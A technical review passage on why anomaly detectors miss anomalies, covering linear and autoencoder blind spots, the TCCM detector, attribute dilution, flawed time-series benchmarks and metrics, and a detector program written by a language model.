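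Suppose all the normal cases lie on the line $x_2 = x_1$, between 0 and 10. PCA learns the line but not where the data on it stop. The anomaly score is the mean squared error between a point and PCA's reconstruction of it. PCA rebuilds (1000, 1000) exactly, so it scores zero, but rebuilds (5, 6) as (5.5, 5.5), which scores 0.25. The detector therefore gives a small mismatch in the middle of the normal range a higher score than a reading 100 times larger than any it was trained on. The normal cases also score zero, so any threshold that catches (1000, 1000) flags all of them. If the sensors are slightly noisy, normal cases score a little above zero, and (1000, 1000) scores lower than any of them.

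An upper limit of 12 on each measurement would easily close this gap. It would catch (1000, 1000), and the reconstruction error would still catch (5, 6). Other anomalies pass both checks. For example, a plant might have two pumps that normally never run together, with flows such as (8, 0) or (0, 7). If a control fault starts both, giving (8, 7), each flow is still within its usual range. A linear map reconstructs a sum as the sum of its reconstructed parts, so if it reconstructs (8, 0) and (0, 7) correctly, it must also reconstruct (8, 7) correctly, and the reconstruction error for the fault is zero.

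In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) prove the general result that a linear map that preserves several groups of normal cases must also preserve every combination of them. Keeping fewer directions is a poor remedy because the map may then discard what is particular to each group and give high scores to normal cases. Detecting anomalous combinations requires a non-linear model or an added input, such as the product of the two flows.

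### Non-linear networks have blind spots too

Bouman and Heskes found that non-linear autoencoders can fail in similar ways to linear ones. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. As inputs move away from the training data, they can reach a point after which no more units switch on or off. Beyond that point the network is linear, so the proof for linear networks suggests how it can fail.

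To check this, Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on artificial data with two measurements per point. Some of them rebuilt points far outside the data almost perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the region of the normal data. A deeper network, with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units on either side of its one-number bottleneck, did this too. Sigmoid units, which level off at high and low inputs, largely avoided the problem far from the data. But when the normal data formed two clusters, a sigmoid network also accurately rebuilt points in the gap between them.

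They then trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. The network compressed each image to two numbers, so they could search the whole range of compressed values for points with low reconstruction error. They found one outside the region used by the training digits and decoded it into an image that shared some features with the digits but resembled none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal image was 8.47. In a network trained on 0 and 1, a constructed blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for any normal image was 1.61.

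The units of these figures are unclear. Bouman and Heskes define the error as an average over pixels, but pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an average can't reach 8.47. That figure is presumably a total over the image, and the comparison is valid only if 0.014 is a total too. A total that low is plausible, because Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that any autoencoder with continuous layers and bounded outputs rebuilds at least one image exactly, but the image with the 0.014 error is worrying because it looked like none of the training digits.

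A constructed image also doesn't show how often real anomalies fall into such gaps. The results varied with the choice of digits and the random seed for the network's starting weights. Some gaps disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Some of what the network rebuilt outside its training data was harmless, such as a 1 drawn at an unusual slant. Bouman and Heskes advise users to search a trained autoencoder for well-rebuilt anomalies before relying on it. With a larger bottleneck, this search requires an optimisation method because there are too many compressed values to check one by one.

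Yamaç and colleagues reproduced the network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on real anomalies, the other seven digits. Its AUROC was 0.866. Widening the bottleneck from two numbers to nine raised this to 0.893, so the original network had too little capacity. But the wider network still rebuilt the digit 1 well, though it had never been trained on it.

Part of the cause is the training objective. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) explains that an autoencoder learns to reduce its error on normal examples and can learn to rebuild other things along the way. Yamaç and colleagues changed the objective so that the network also saw damaged copies of normal images. It had to output the clean original and was penalised if its output came too close to the damaged copy. They trained networks on clean photographs and tested them on 16 sets of degraded ones.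 An ordinary autoencoder with 830,000 parameters had an average AUROC of 0.504, no better than guessing. A network of the same size trained with the new objective reached 0.929. On underwater photographs, a kind of degradation absent from training, the AUROC rose from 0.295 to 0.967. Since the networks were the same size, the ordinary autoencoder's failure was due to how it was trained.

Some anomalies in the same experiment are easier to rebuild than normal cases. Variational autoencoders tend to lose fine detail, and blurred photographs have less of it than sharp ones. The variational autoencoder in this experiment rebuilt blurred photographs better than clean ones. Its AUROC for blur was 0.133, so it usually ranked a blurred photograph as more normal than a clean one.

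### Does an autoencoder need a bottleneck?

Designers usually make an autoencoder compress its input because they fear that it would otherwise learn the identity function, which copies any input to the output, and so give every anomaly a score of zero. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, tested this by removing the bottleneck. They either made the middle layer at least as wide as the input or added skip connections, which carry information around that layer. The table gives the average AUROC of their ordinary autoencoders.

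| Normal data and anomalies | Bottleneck | Wide middle layer | Skip connections | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects; house numbers | 0.686 | 0.692 | 0.816 | 0.820 |
| Clothing; handwritten digits | 0.986 | 0.976 | 0.912 | 0.858 |
| Eight tables of measurements | 0.819 | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.848 |

None of these networks had learned to copy everything, because their AUROC would then have been close to 0.5. Removing the bottleneck improved detection for everyday objects and the tables but worsened it for clothing. Most of the change came from the skip connections, and widening the middle layer had little effect on any of the three. Yong and Brintrup suggest that the optimiser, the non-linear layers and the limits on the weights all make exact copying hard to learn.

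These results are compatible with those of Bouman and Heskes, whose network rebuilt an image that was not a digit, even though its bottleneck held only two numbers. A network with a narrow bottleneck can still copy some anomalies, though it can't copy every input. Ordinary training may not lead a network to copy everything, even when it has no bottleneck and is able to do so. The width of the bottleneck is therefore a poor guide to which anomalies a detector will miss.

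### A small network trained to output the negative of its input

One recent detector has no bottleneck at all. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, call it Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching, or TCCM. It is for tables of data and learns only from normal cases. The name comes from flow matching, a way of training a network to move points from one distribution to another. TCCM tries to move every normal case $z$ straight to the origin, which is the average normal case once each measurement has been standardised. The movement required is $-z$, so the network $f$ learns to output the negative of its input. It also receives a number $t$ between 0 and 1 that represents time. The anomaly score is the length of the remaining error,

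$$S(z) = \lVert f(z,t) + z \rVert.$$

Suppose a healthy pump has standardised readings of (0.5, −0.2) and the network outputs (−0.49, 0.21). Their sum is (0.01, 0.01), which gives a score of about 0.014. For a failing pump at (4, −3), the network might output (−2.5, 1.2), so the sum is (1.5, −1.8) and the score is about 2.3. The two components of the sum also show how much each measurement contributed to the score.

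Algebraically, TCCM seems to be an autoencoder, although Li and colleagues insist that it is not. Flipping the sign of the network's output turns it into a network trained to reproduce its input, with the reconstruction error as its score. The target is the same at every $t$, and changing $t$ when scoring made almost no difference to the results. Li and colleagues found that TCCM matched or beat an autoencoder with the same time input on eight datasets, but that autoencoder had a bottleneck and TCCM does not, so the comparison may be more evidence about bottlenecks than about flow matching.

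Li and colleagues compared TCCM with 44 other methods on 47 datasets, running each combination five times. TCCM had the best average rank for AUROC, 5.7 out of 45, and the best for a precision-based measure. However, it did not differ significantly from nine other leading methods in a conservative statistical test. Some of those nine are old and simple, such as kernel density estimation, which scores a case by how sparse normal examples are around it.

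The choice of training data also affected the older methods' ranks. In the main comparison, TCCM learned from normal cases alone, but several older methods did not. When Li and colleagues trained those methods on normal cases alone too, the average AUROC rank of a nearest-neighbour method improved from 26.4 to 9.2, though TCCM still came first. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) reports a separate comparison in which the best method depended strongly on the data. PCA had an AUROC of 95.0 out of 100 against TCCM's 69.5 on one set of heart recordings, but 81.0 against 90.7 on a set of network attacks.

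The gain in speed is clearer. On large datasets, TCCM scored cases 86 times as fast as LUNAR, which ranked third, and 1,573 times as fast as DTE-NonParametric, which ranked second. On the widest large table, with 299,285 rows and 500 columns, DTE-NonParametric took over 13 hours and TCCM took at most three seconds. DTE-NonParametric trained much faster, but TCCM was still about 79 times as fast overall.

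### What the designers of TCCM concede

In an appendix, Li and colleagues list three limitations. They tested TCCM only on tabular data, and only on a benchmark rather than in hospitals or banks. For efficiency, they also chose a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units, and they leave open whether a more sophisticated design would do better. In a statement on broader impacts, they write that this choice "may cap the model's capability to discern highly complex patterns" and could limit TCCM's use in safety-critical applications where a false negative or a false positive is extremely costly.

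The TCCM paper warns about what might happen and doesn't claim that the small network has caused any particular miss. It doesn't test a larger network, so it provides no evidence that one would miss less. The experiments measured ranking rather than the miss rate at a chosen threshold, so they can't show whether TCCM would meet a safety requirement. But the warning deserves more prominence than an appendix gives it, since the paper opens with fraud detection and medical diagnosis as reasons for the work. *Flow Mismatching* (2026), which describes a related detector for images, acknowledges a similar risk. If the network is under-trained or not expressive enough, the gap between its scores for normal images and anomalies may become less reliable.

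Two further limits follow from the formula for TCCM's score, although Li and colleagues do not discuss either.

If the network learned $f(z,t) = -z$ for every input, every case would score zero and the detector would miss every anomaly. This function also perfectly solves the training task. TCCM therefore works only because the network learns the task well near the normal data and badly elsewhere. Li and colleagues discuss the risk of a trivial solution, but their example is a network that outputs $z$. They argue that a network with several ReLU layers is very unlikely to learn that function. Yet their network can represent $-z$ exactly for up to 128 measurements, using one unit for the positive part of each measurement and another for the negative part.

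The benchmark results show that training seldom goes this far in practice. Still, Li and colleagues used between one and 5,000 passes through the training data, depending on the dataset. They chose the number without labelled anomalies, as a real user would have to. Such a user could not easily tell whether more training had improved the detector or left it unable to detect anomalies.

The second limit concerns the word "provably" in the title. Li and colleagues prove that if the network's output changes by at most $L$ times any change in its input, then

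$$|S(x_1) - S(x_2)| \le (L+1)\,\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert.$$

This is a Lipschitz bound. It usefully guarantees that a small sensor error can't change the score much, but it doesn't limit the number of misses. A detector that gives every case a score of zero satisfies the bound and misses every anomaly. The bound also guarantees that a detector misses anomalies that are close enough to a low-scoring normal case. If $L$ is 1, the threshold is 1 and a normal case scores 0.2, any anomaly less than 0.4 away from that case must score below the threshold.

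Li and colleagues also prove that anomalies score higher than normal cases on average in an idealised setting. The proof assumes that the network's output is wrong for anomalies, which itself needs to be proved. They support this assumption with experiments on artificial data, but even if anomalies score higher on average, some could still score low.

### Can cost weighting make up for low capacity?

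Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, tested cost-weighted training on simple and more complex models, using a simulated wheeled robot crossing an arena with eight obstacles. Each model used the last second of sensor data to predict whether the robot would fail within the next five seconds. Straying more than three metres from the direct route counted as a failure with a cost of 1, and coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle counted as a near-miss with a cost of 5. Ferzana trained each model twice, first with weights that only balanced failures against normal cases, and then with weights that also rose with the cost of the failure, so that a near-miss counted 11 times as much as a normal case.

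The table compares logistic regression with boosted trees. The missed cost is an average over five test sets. The trees' false-alarm rates, and both models' precision at the simulation's original mix of cases, are calculated from other figures Ferzana reports.

| | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, cost-weighted | Boosted trees | Boosted trees, cost-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cost | 1,940 | 313 | 24 | 7 |
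| False-alarm rate | 14.3% | 33.3% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| AUROC | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Precision, original mix | 34% | 20% | 86% | 81% |

Cost weighting reduced the missed cost of logistic regression by 84%, but its false-alarm rate more than doubled and its AUROC fell slightly. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from raising more alarms, which a lower threshold would also do. Ferzana tested a lower threshold, but at a different false-alarm rate (23.7%), so we can't tell whether weighting would do better at the same rate. The paper's only comparison at matched false-alarm rates is between this fixed weighting and a version that adapts to the robot's speed, sensor noise and distance from obstacles. The adaptive version caught 98.6% of near-misses and the fixed one 98.4%, which suggests the adaptive version's larger gains elsewhere also came mostly from extra false alarms.

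The trees without cost weighting had less than a tenth of the missed cost of the weighted logistic regression and far fewer false alarms, so no cost ratio could make the logistic regression the better choice. Unlike Epic's two sepsis models, these models learned from the same inputs and labels, so the difference can be attributed to the type of model, and cost weighting did not make up for the logistic regression's low capacity.

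These data are a weak basis for predictions about real robots. The robot never hit anything in about a million time steps, so the cost of 25 that Ferzana had assigned to collisions never applied. The inputs include the quantities that define a failure, which are the distance to the nearest obstacle and the distance from the planned route. The five-second window also begins at the present moment, so a model sometimes only had to recognise that the robot was already too close. Trees are well suited to a rule such as "closer than 0.8 metres", which may exaggerate their advantage.

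Ferzana also kept only 30,000 of about 271,000 normal cases for the evaluation. With all of them included, the extra false alarms from weighting the logistic regression would be worthwhile only if a near-miss were at least 32 times as bad as a false alarm.

In a second simulation with a less careful controller, 108 of 600 runs ended in a collision. Weighting helped logistic regression catch 96.6% of collision cases, up from 85.0%, but raised its false-alarm rate from 23.5% to 41.3%. The adaptive version caught 98.4% but flagged 79.9% of normal cases, a trade-off Ferzana considers defensible only where collisions are catastrophic.

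A test on data from a real robot looks more favourable to the simple model. With weighting, logistic regression caught every sharp turn away from a wall, up from 68%, but about 31% of its alarms were false. Weighted trees caught 99% of the turns. These turns were successful manoeuvres, not failures. The data came from one continuous run, which Ferzana cut into overlapping windows and split at random into training and test data, so nearly identical windows could appear in both.

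### The case for simple models

Simple models are fast, but the advantage matters only if the alternative is too slow. Ferzana's logistic regression took less than a thousandth of a millisecond per prediction, and the boosted trees took five thousandths. That difference doesn't matter for a robot that predicts five seconds ahead. Speed matters more for a bank that has to score a payment before it goes through, or for a battery-powered sensor. TCCM shows that a neural network can also be fast if it is small and scores each case in one step.

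Simple models can also need less data, because they have fewer parameters to estimate. A logistic regression on Ferzana's 21 inputs has 22 parameters, while TCCM's network would have about 110,000 for the same inputs. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* lists nearest-neighbour methods and isolation forests among the older methods that remain competitive on tables of data. Isolation forests measure how quickly random splits separate a case from the rest. But having few parameters helps only if the model's form suits the problem, and a larger network doesn't always need more examples. TCCM, for example, had its best average rank, 4.4, on the 12 datasets with fewer than 1,000 cases.

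The best argument for a simple model is that people can inspect it. An engineer who uses PCA can write down the surface on which every point scores zero, ask which real faults would lie on it, and add a limit or another measurement to catch them. With a non-linear autoencoder, the engineer has to search for such points and can't be sure of finding them all. Retraining the network may move them, so the engineer has to repeat the search.

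Some detectors try to combine a network with rules that people can read, but this can make detection worse. The network in *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) learns ranges of normal values, and a certified version has a verified guarantee about how it rebuilds cases that fall outside them. On six datasets, certification lowered the average AUROC from 0.908 to 0.851. The guarantee also doesn't cover cases that violate only some of the ranges, and most real anomalies are probably of this kind, according to the paper.

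## Do larger models miss fewer anomalies?

Larger models sometimes catch anomalies that a simple model misses because it cannot represent them. But they usually also take in more features of each case, most of them irrelevant to the anomaly that matters. *No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) proves that extra features alone can make a detector miss more anomalies.

### How irrelevant attributes hide an anomaly

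Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen describe each case by $d$ attributes. In normal cases the attributes are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An anomaly differs in one attribute, whose average is $\Delta$ instead of 0. The detector doesn't know which attribute that is, so it gives them all equal weight and uses the squared distance from the average case as its anomaly score:

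$$S = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2.$$

For normal cases, $S$ averages $d$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. For anomalies it averages $d + \Delta^2$ (one line of the proof misprints this as $2d + \Delta^2$). Extra attributes therefore increase the random spread of the scores but leave the difference between the two averages at $\Delta^2$. If the threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at $f$, then for large $d$ the sensitivity is approximately

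$$s \approx f + \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}}\,\varphi(y),$$

where $y$ is the threshold's distance above the normal average in standard deviations, and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The second term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so sensitivity falls towards the false-alarm rate, which is what a detector that raises alarms at random would achieve.

The table gives the sensitivity for an anomaly shifted by 3 standard deviations, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

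| Attributes | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 49% | 16% | 7.5% |

Reiss and colleagues found a similar effect in a small medical dataset. They gave a nearest-neighbour detector the records of healthy patients and tested whether it gave higher scores to patients with diabetes. They added eight attributes one at a time, starting with the most relevant. AUROC rose until the fourth and fell with each attribute after that. A user without labelled patients could not copy this procedure, because ranking attributes by relevance requires knowing who has diabetes.

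The theorem depends on the detector's scoring rule. If a detector with 100 attributes raises an alarm when any single attribute is extreme enough, instead of adding up the squares, it catches about 35% of the anomalies in the example rather than 16%, at the same 5% false-alarm rate. That is still far below 85%, because any of the 100 attributes can trigger a false alarm, so each needs a stricter threshold.

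The result also reverses if the anomaly affects many attributes. When an anomaly shifts every attribute by half a standard deviation, checking one attribute catches only 8% of such anomalies, while the sum of squares across 100 attributes catches about half. Extra sensors on a pump therefore help if a failing bearing affects heat, vibration and noise together, but make detection worse if most of them measure something unrelated.

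$d$ is the number of attributes, not parameters, so a network with a million parameters can still have a $d$ of ten if it summarises each case in ten numbers. The theorem is a reason for caution about large, unweighted descriptions of a case, which large models often produce but don't have to.

### Information that a detector has but doesn't use

Reiss and colleagues also tested image networks. They used each network to turn photographs into lists of features, then scored each photograph by its distance from the nearest normal examples. They also trained a simple linear classifier on the same features, using labelled anomalies. If the classifier detects anomalies that the distance score misses, the features contain the information needed to detect them, but the distance score gives that information too little weight.

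The distance score often did much worse than the linear classifier. In photographs of faces, the pretrained network DINO had an AUROC of 100 out of 100 when the anomaly was an unfamiliar person. When the anomaly was an unfamiliar facial expression, the distance score reached only 60.0, while the linear classifier reached 89.2. For unusual beard styles in another set of photographs, the distance score reached 60.6 and the linear classifier 94.2.

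A user who knows which attribute matters can train the network to focus on it without any examples of anomalies. When Reiss and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the expressions of normal faces, AUROC for detecting unfamiliar expressions rose from 54.7 to 70.8. Guiding the network to the wrong attribute can be worse than giving it no guidance. An unguided network had an AUROC of 87.9 for detecting unfamiliar car models, which rose to 96.8 when researchers trained it to distinguish car models and fell to 67.1 when they trained it to distinguish the direction the car faced.

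These experiments support the claim that detectors weight attributes badly, but they are weak evidence that larger networks do worse. DINO used a larger network than most of the others and did about as well or slightly better on average. Networks pretrained on large image collections also beat one trained only on the normal photographs. In detecting the faces of unfamiliar people, the pretrained networks had AUROCs of at least 98.2, compared with 83.2 for the network without pretraining.

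### Two direct tests of size

In *Just Repair*, Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler (2026) vary the width of a small network for time series, which are measurements recorded over time. They add noise to stretches of normal data and train the network to remove it. A new stretch gets a high anomaly score if the network alters it a lot. They report AUC-PR, which averages precision over all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing scores about the base rate, around 5% in these data.

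| Width | Parameters, for ten measurements | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 300 | 0.357 |
| 64 | about 5,900 | 0.405 |
| 128 | about 20,000 | 0.404 |

The smallest network was clearly too small, but more than tripling the parameters after the first increase in width didn't improve the result, and neither did adding a second layer block (0.401). Removing the random noise from training lowered the full network's result to 0.358, so the training method mattered about as much as the first increase in width.

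Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, found that larger networks were no better at detecting slow sensor drift. In simulations of four walking robots, a network predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and a detector raised an alarm when the prediction errors became unusually large. Hong then made the velocity readings drift slowly away from the true values. The slowest drift that could be detected was essentially the same for networks with 128, 512 and 1,024 hidden units, although the larger ones predicted normal readings better. On one robot, the average error fell from 0.254 to 0.145.

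Hong's explanation is that the detector measures each error relative to the usual spread of errors. A better network makes smaller errors in normal operation, but their spread shrinks too, so the detector flags smaller errors. For the detection limit to stay the same, drift must also add proportionally less error in the better network. Hong assumes this scaling but doesn't explain why it should occur.

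The two results are compatible. Özer and colleagues found a gain only when they started from a very small network, and Hong's smallest network may already have been large enough for its task. Once a model captures the main normal patterns, a miss is more likely to come from the scoring rule or the measurements. Hong's experiment also shows that a lower error on normal data is poor evidence that a model misses fewer anomalies.

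Neither test covers very large models, and Özer and colleagues trained each network only once per series. They do compare their new network with AxonAD, their earlier one, which has about 18 times as many parameters. AxonAD did better on series with several measurements (0.437 against 0.404) but worse on series with only one (0.134 against 0.201). On the single-measurement series, Matrix Profile did better than both, scoring 0.292. It has no network to train and looks for the stretch of data least like any other.

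### Changes that no network noticed

None of the detectors caught some of Hong's drifts, whatever their size. These drifts rose and fell in a regular wave instead of growing steadily. Hong argues that the positive and negative deviations cancel out. This explanation seems incomplete, because squared errors cannot cancel and one of the detectors used only five steps of a 100-step wave.

Part of the explanation may be that the wave was much smaller than the steady drift. At a setting of 0.01, the steady drift grew by 0.01 per step, reaching 7 after 700 steps, while the wave never exceeded 0.01. Even the largest wave peaked at 0.5, and a steady drift of 0.001 per step passes that level before the end of the run. The experiment doesn't show that a periodic fault as large as the steady ones would escape detection.

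One of the robots, a one-legged hopper, fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began at one drift rate, and no detector raised an alarm. The detectors needed about 50 steps of data. The hopper was already unstable and fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift. Still, a larger network would not have helped if the detector needed more time than the robot had before it fell.

### Benchmarks that one line of code could solve

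Researchers have disagreed for years about whether complex detectors beat simple ones, partly because they tested the detectors on poor data. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the most popular datasets, from Yahoo, NASA, the software company Numenta and a research group's archive called OMNI. They found that many of the anomalies were trivial to spot. Some test series consisted mostly of anomalies, and in others the anomalies tended to come at the end, so a program that always flagged the last reading would do well.

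Many of the labels were also wrong. A record of New York taxi demand has five labeled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that equally deserved labels, such as Independence Day and a large protest. If a detector had flagged those seven, they would have counted as false alarms.

Wu and Keogh showed that a single line of code could solve 316 of Yahoo's 367 series. They used the labels to choose the settings for each series, so the line of code is not a usable detector, but it does show that success on those series is not evidence in favor of a complicated detector. They knew of no paper with strong, reproducible evidence that deep learning beat much simpler methods. They urged researchers to abandon the four archives and released a new one, the UCR archive, with exactly one anomaly per series.

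In 2024, Liu and Paparrizos released TSB-AD, a larger benchmark of 1,070 checked series from 40 datasets, in *The Elephant in the Room*. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) explains that TSB-AD keeps the series for tuning a detector separate from those for the final test. This prevents researchers from choosing the settings that happen to do best on the test. According to Yao and colleagues, choosing settings that way had made some complex methods for finding anomalies in video look better than they were. When they tested every method without doing this, one of the oldest and simplest came first in all ten comparisons.

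Even with better benchmarks, researchers have not found a single best detector. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) notes that surveys agree no detector suits every kind of time series. In the 2025 comparison by Zhong and colleagues, an old linear method had the best average rank.

### Scores that hide misses

Performance measures that use point adjustment can make nearly any detector look good, because a detector that flags one reading within an anomaly gets credit for flagging all of them. Suppose anomalies last 1,000 readings each and make up 5% of the data. A program that flags 1% of readings at random will almost certainly flag at least one reading in every anomaly. After point adjustment, its sensitivity is close to 100% and its precision appears to be 84%, although its true precision is 5%. TSB-AD excludes this adjustment, according to *PaAno+* (2026).

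It is reasonable to count a long failure as caught if one alarm goes off in time, but not to count that alarm as 1,000 successes when calculating precision. It is better to count whole failures and separate alarms.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (Dhyani and Mukherjea, 2026) compared six versions of four neural networks on records from IBM's cloud service, using a score that rewards early detection. A network called TimesNet came first with 29.1, and an improved version of an older, simpler network scored 21.3. The scores alone don't show that TimesNet caught only six of 18 incidents and raised 110 false alarms, while the simpler network caught five and raised 66. TimesNet is preferable only if catching one more incident justifies 44 more false alarms.

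None of the six detectors caught more than six incidents, although Dhyani and Mukherjea write that some of them detect "most anomaly events". The detectors' precision, counted by incident, was only 3% to 7%, even though they raised false alarms on just 0.3% to 1.3% of normal time steps.

AUROC can be similarly reassuring. Özer and colleagues' network had an AUROC of 0.802 and an AUC-PR of 0.404 on the same data. AUC-PR is more sensitive to false alarms when anomalies are rare, but it averages over many thresholds, so it doesn't give the miss rate at the threshold in use. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* analyses 37 metrics and attributes much of the uncertainty about which detectors are best to flawed evaluation.

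The most useful measure of misses is the share of separate anomalies a detector catches at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance. The UCR archive allows a simple version of this test, in which only the detector's highest-scoring point in each series counts, and the detector succeeds if that point falls on the anomaly. In Özer and colleagues' comparison, Matrix Profile found 55% of the anomalies and the best neural network found 43%. Their own network had the highest AUC-PR of the neural networks but found only 37%, behind three others.

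### Why a good forecaster can be a poor detector

Several groups have pretrained large networks on huge collections of time series, mostly to forecast the next values or rebuild missing ones. A user can apply such a network to new data with little or no further training and treat large errors as anomalies. According to *Normality Constraint Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a network that has learned a very wide range of patterns can also forecast or rebuild the anomalies. Autoencoders have the same weakness, and greater capability can make it worse in large pretrained networks.

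Zhou and colleagues tested eight pretrained models on ten datasets using VUS-PR, a version of AUC-PR that tolerates alarms slightly before or after an anomaly. The models' average scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.28. The researchers then added a small module, with about 14,000 parameters, that learned from five normal examples and pulled the output towards the normal patterns of that dataset. The averages rose to between 0.28 and 0.34, with no change to the large models.

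Much of the gain comes from one dataset, from a water-treatment test plant, where the VUS-PR of a model called Aurora rose from 0.13 to 0.65. Aurora's average VUS-PR improved by 58% across all ten datasets. Without that dataset the improvement is 31%, which is still substantial for such a small addition.

In *TimeRadar*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) pretrain a network specifically to find anomalies. They argue that an anomaly can look normal in one representation and stand out in another. An odd seasonal pattern may be hard to see in the raw readings but clear in their frequencies, while an odd shape may be easier to see in the raw readings. Their network learns a mixture of the two representations for each series. They report that it beat competing methods by an average of 10.5% on AUROC and 29.4% on AUC-PR. If their explanation is right, the gain comes more from how the data is represented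 than from the network's size.

### A short program written by a language model

A language model can also write a detector instead of acting as one. Berghaus (2026), in *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repeatedly revise and test a short Python program. The model made about 100 attempts in an hour. The search inserted artificial anomalies into part of the training data and scored each program on those, so it never used real labels.

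The best program for single measurements is small enough for an engineer to read. It describes each stretch of data with 19 numbers, mostly about how the data's energy is divided between high and low frequencies, and measures how far those numbers are from normal. A second program does something similar for several measurements at once. Berghaus compared both programs with other detectors on 16 groups of data from TSB-AD. The table shows the average VUS-PR for each type of data, on a scale of 0 to 100.

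| Detector | One measurement | Several measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written by Opus 4.8 | 53.9 | 35.2 |
| Time-RCD, a network pretrained on artificial anomalies | 50.6 | 26.0 |
| PCA | 32.6 | 31.4 |
| OmniAnomaly, a network trained on each series | 30.3 | 31.7 |

Pretraining helped a great deal on series with a single measurement, where Time-RCD came close to the new program. On series with several measurements, however, Time-RCD did worse than PCA, a linear method. Five of the 16 groups come from archives that Wu and Keogh wanted researchers to abandon, though the data in TSB-AD has since been cleaned up. Without Yahoo and Numenta, the two single-measurement groups among those five, the program leads Time-RCD by a wider margin, 52.9 to 47.1.

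Berghaus also ran a test directly relevant to the theorem about attributes. He kept the program's distance measure but replaced its 19 numbers with a standard set of 22 time-series features, and VUS-PR fell from 53.9 to 28.4. Both versions used the same scoring method and neither contained a neural network, so the whole difference comes from the choice of attributes.

The language model's ability mattered too. GPT 5.6 Terra and the smaller MiniMax-2.5 wrote much weaker programs than Opus for single measurements, though GPT's program for several measurements was slightly better than Opus's. A large model can therefore be useful for designing a tiny detector. The detector needs no graphics processor and takes about 0.06 seconds per series.

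Results were more mixed on a second benchmark, *TAB* (2025). The program for several measurements came first on most metrics, but for single measurements KMeans, a decades-old clustering method, scored higher on the precision-based metrics. Berghaus also warns that the programs may miss types of anomaly that his artificial examples did not include. Opus could have learned something about these public benchmarks during its training, so a test on private data would be more convincing.

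### What a few labelled anomalies add

Users can choose which attributes a detector uses by examining labelled anomalies. In the example with 100 attributes, the sum of squares catches 16% of anomalies. Given one labelled anomaly, a user could pick the attribute with the most extreme value, but this would be the right one only a little more than half the time because the other 99 vary by chance. With five labelled anomalies, the attribute with the most extreme average is almost certainly the right one. A detector that uses only that attribute catches 85% of anomalies.

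The same detector would catch only 5% of anomalies that differ in another attribute, which is no better than chance. Running a general detector alongside it is therefore sensible.

The benchmark by Yao and colleagues measures how much labels help on real tabular data. The table gives AUC-PR for three methods as the share of labelled anomalies in the training data rises. CatBoost and XGBoost are general-purpose methods that combine decision trees, and DevNet is a neural network designed to learn from a few labelled anomalies. The median AUC-PR for methods that use no labels was 0.365.

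| Anomalies labelled | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.521 | 0.715 | 0.842 | 0.883 |
| XGBoost | 0.241 | 0.622 | 0.795 | 0.858 |
| DevNet | 0.555 | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.722 |

With only 1% of the labels, DevNet did much better than the typical method that used none. XGBoost, given the same 1%, did worse than that typical method, so a poor choice of model can waste the labels. With 10% or more of the labels, CatBoost did better than DevNet, whose specialised design had become a disadvantage.

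Large pretrained models did well on tabular data, unlike the forecasting models for time series. With five labelled anomalies per dataset, LimiX, a model pretrained on many other tables, had an AUC-PR of 0.641, against 0.578 for a leading specialised method. One likely reason is that LimiX uses the labels to predict directly whether a case is an anomaly, while a forecasting model only predicts the next reading. LimiX's advantage tended to shrink as the number of attributes grew.

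Label quality also matters. Yao and colleagues found that marking normal cases as anomalies usually did more damage than marking anomalies as normal. Most of these methods already allow for some unnoticed anomalies among the unlabelled cases, but treat the cases marked as anomalies as correct. A bank that labels every suspicious payment as fraud may therefore do worse than one that labels only confirmed frauds. Automatic label cleaning does not always help. It raised AUC-PR by nearly 10 points out of 100 for one fragile method but lowered it by 3 points for TabPFN, a pretrained model that already performed well with wrong labels, probably because the cleaning removed difficult but correct examples.

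### Finding out what is limiting a detector

A team with some labelled anomalies can test whether a larger model is worth using by training a small and a large version on the same data, setting both to the same false-alarm rate, and counting how many held-out anomalies each misses. If the large one misses clearly fewer, the small one had too little capacity. This was true of Özer and colleagues' narrowest network, and of the logistic regression that missed far more robot failures than decision trees did with the same inputs and labels.

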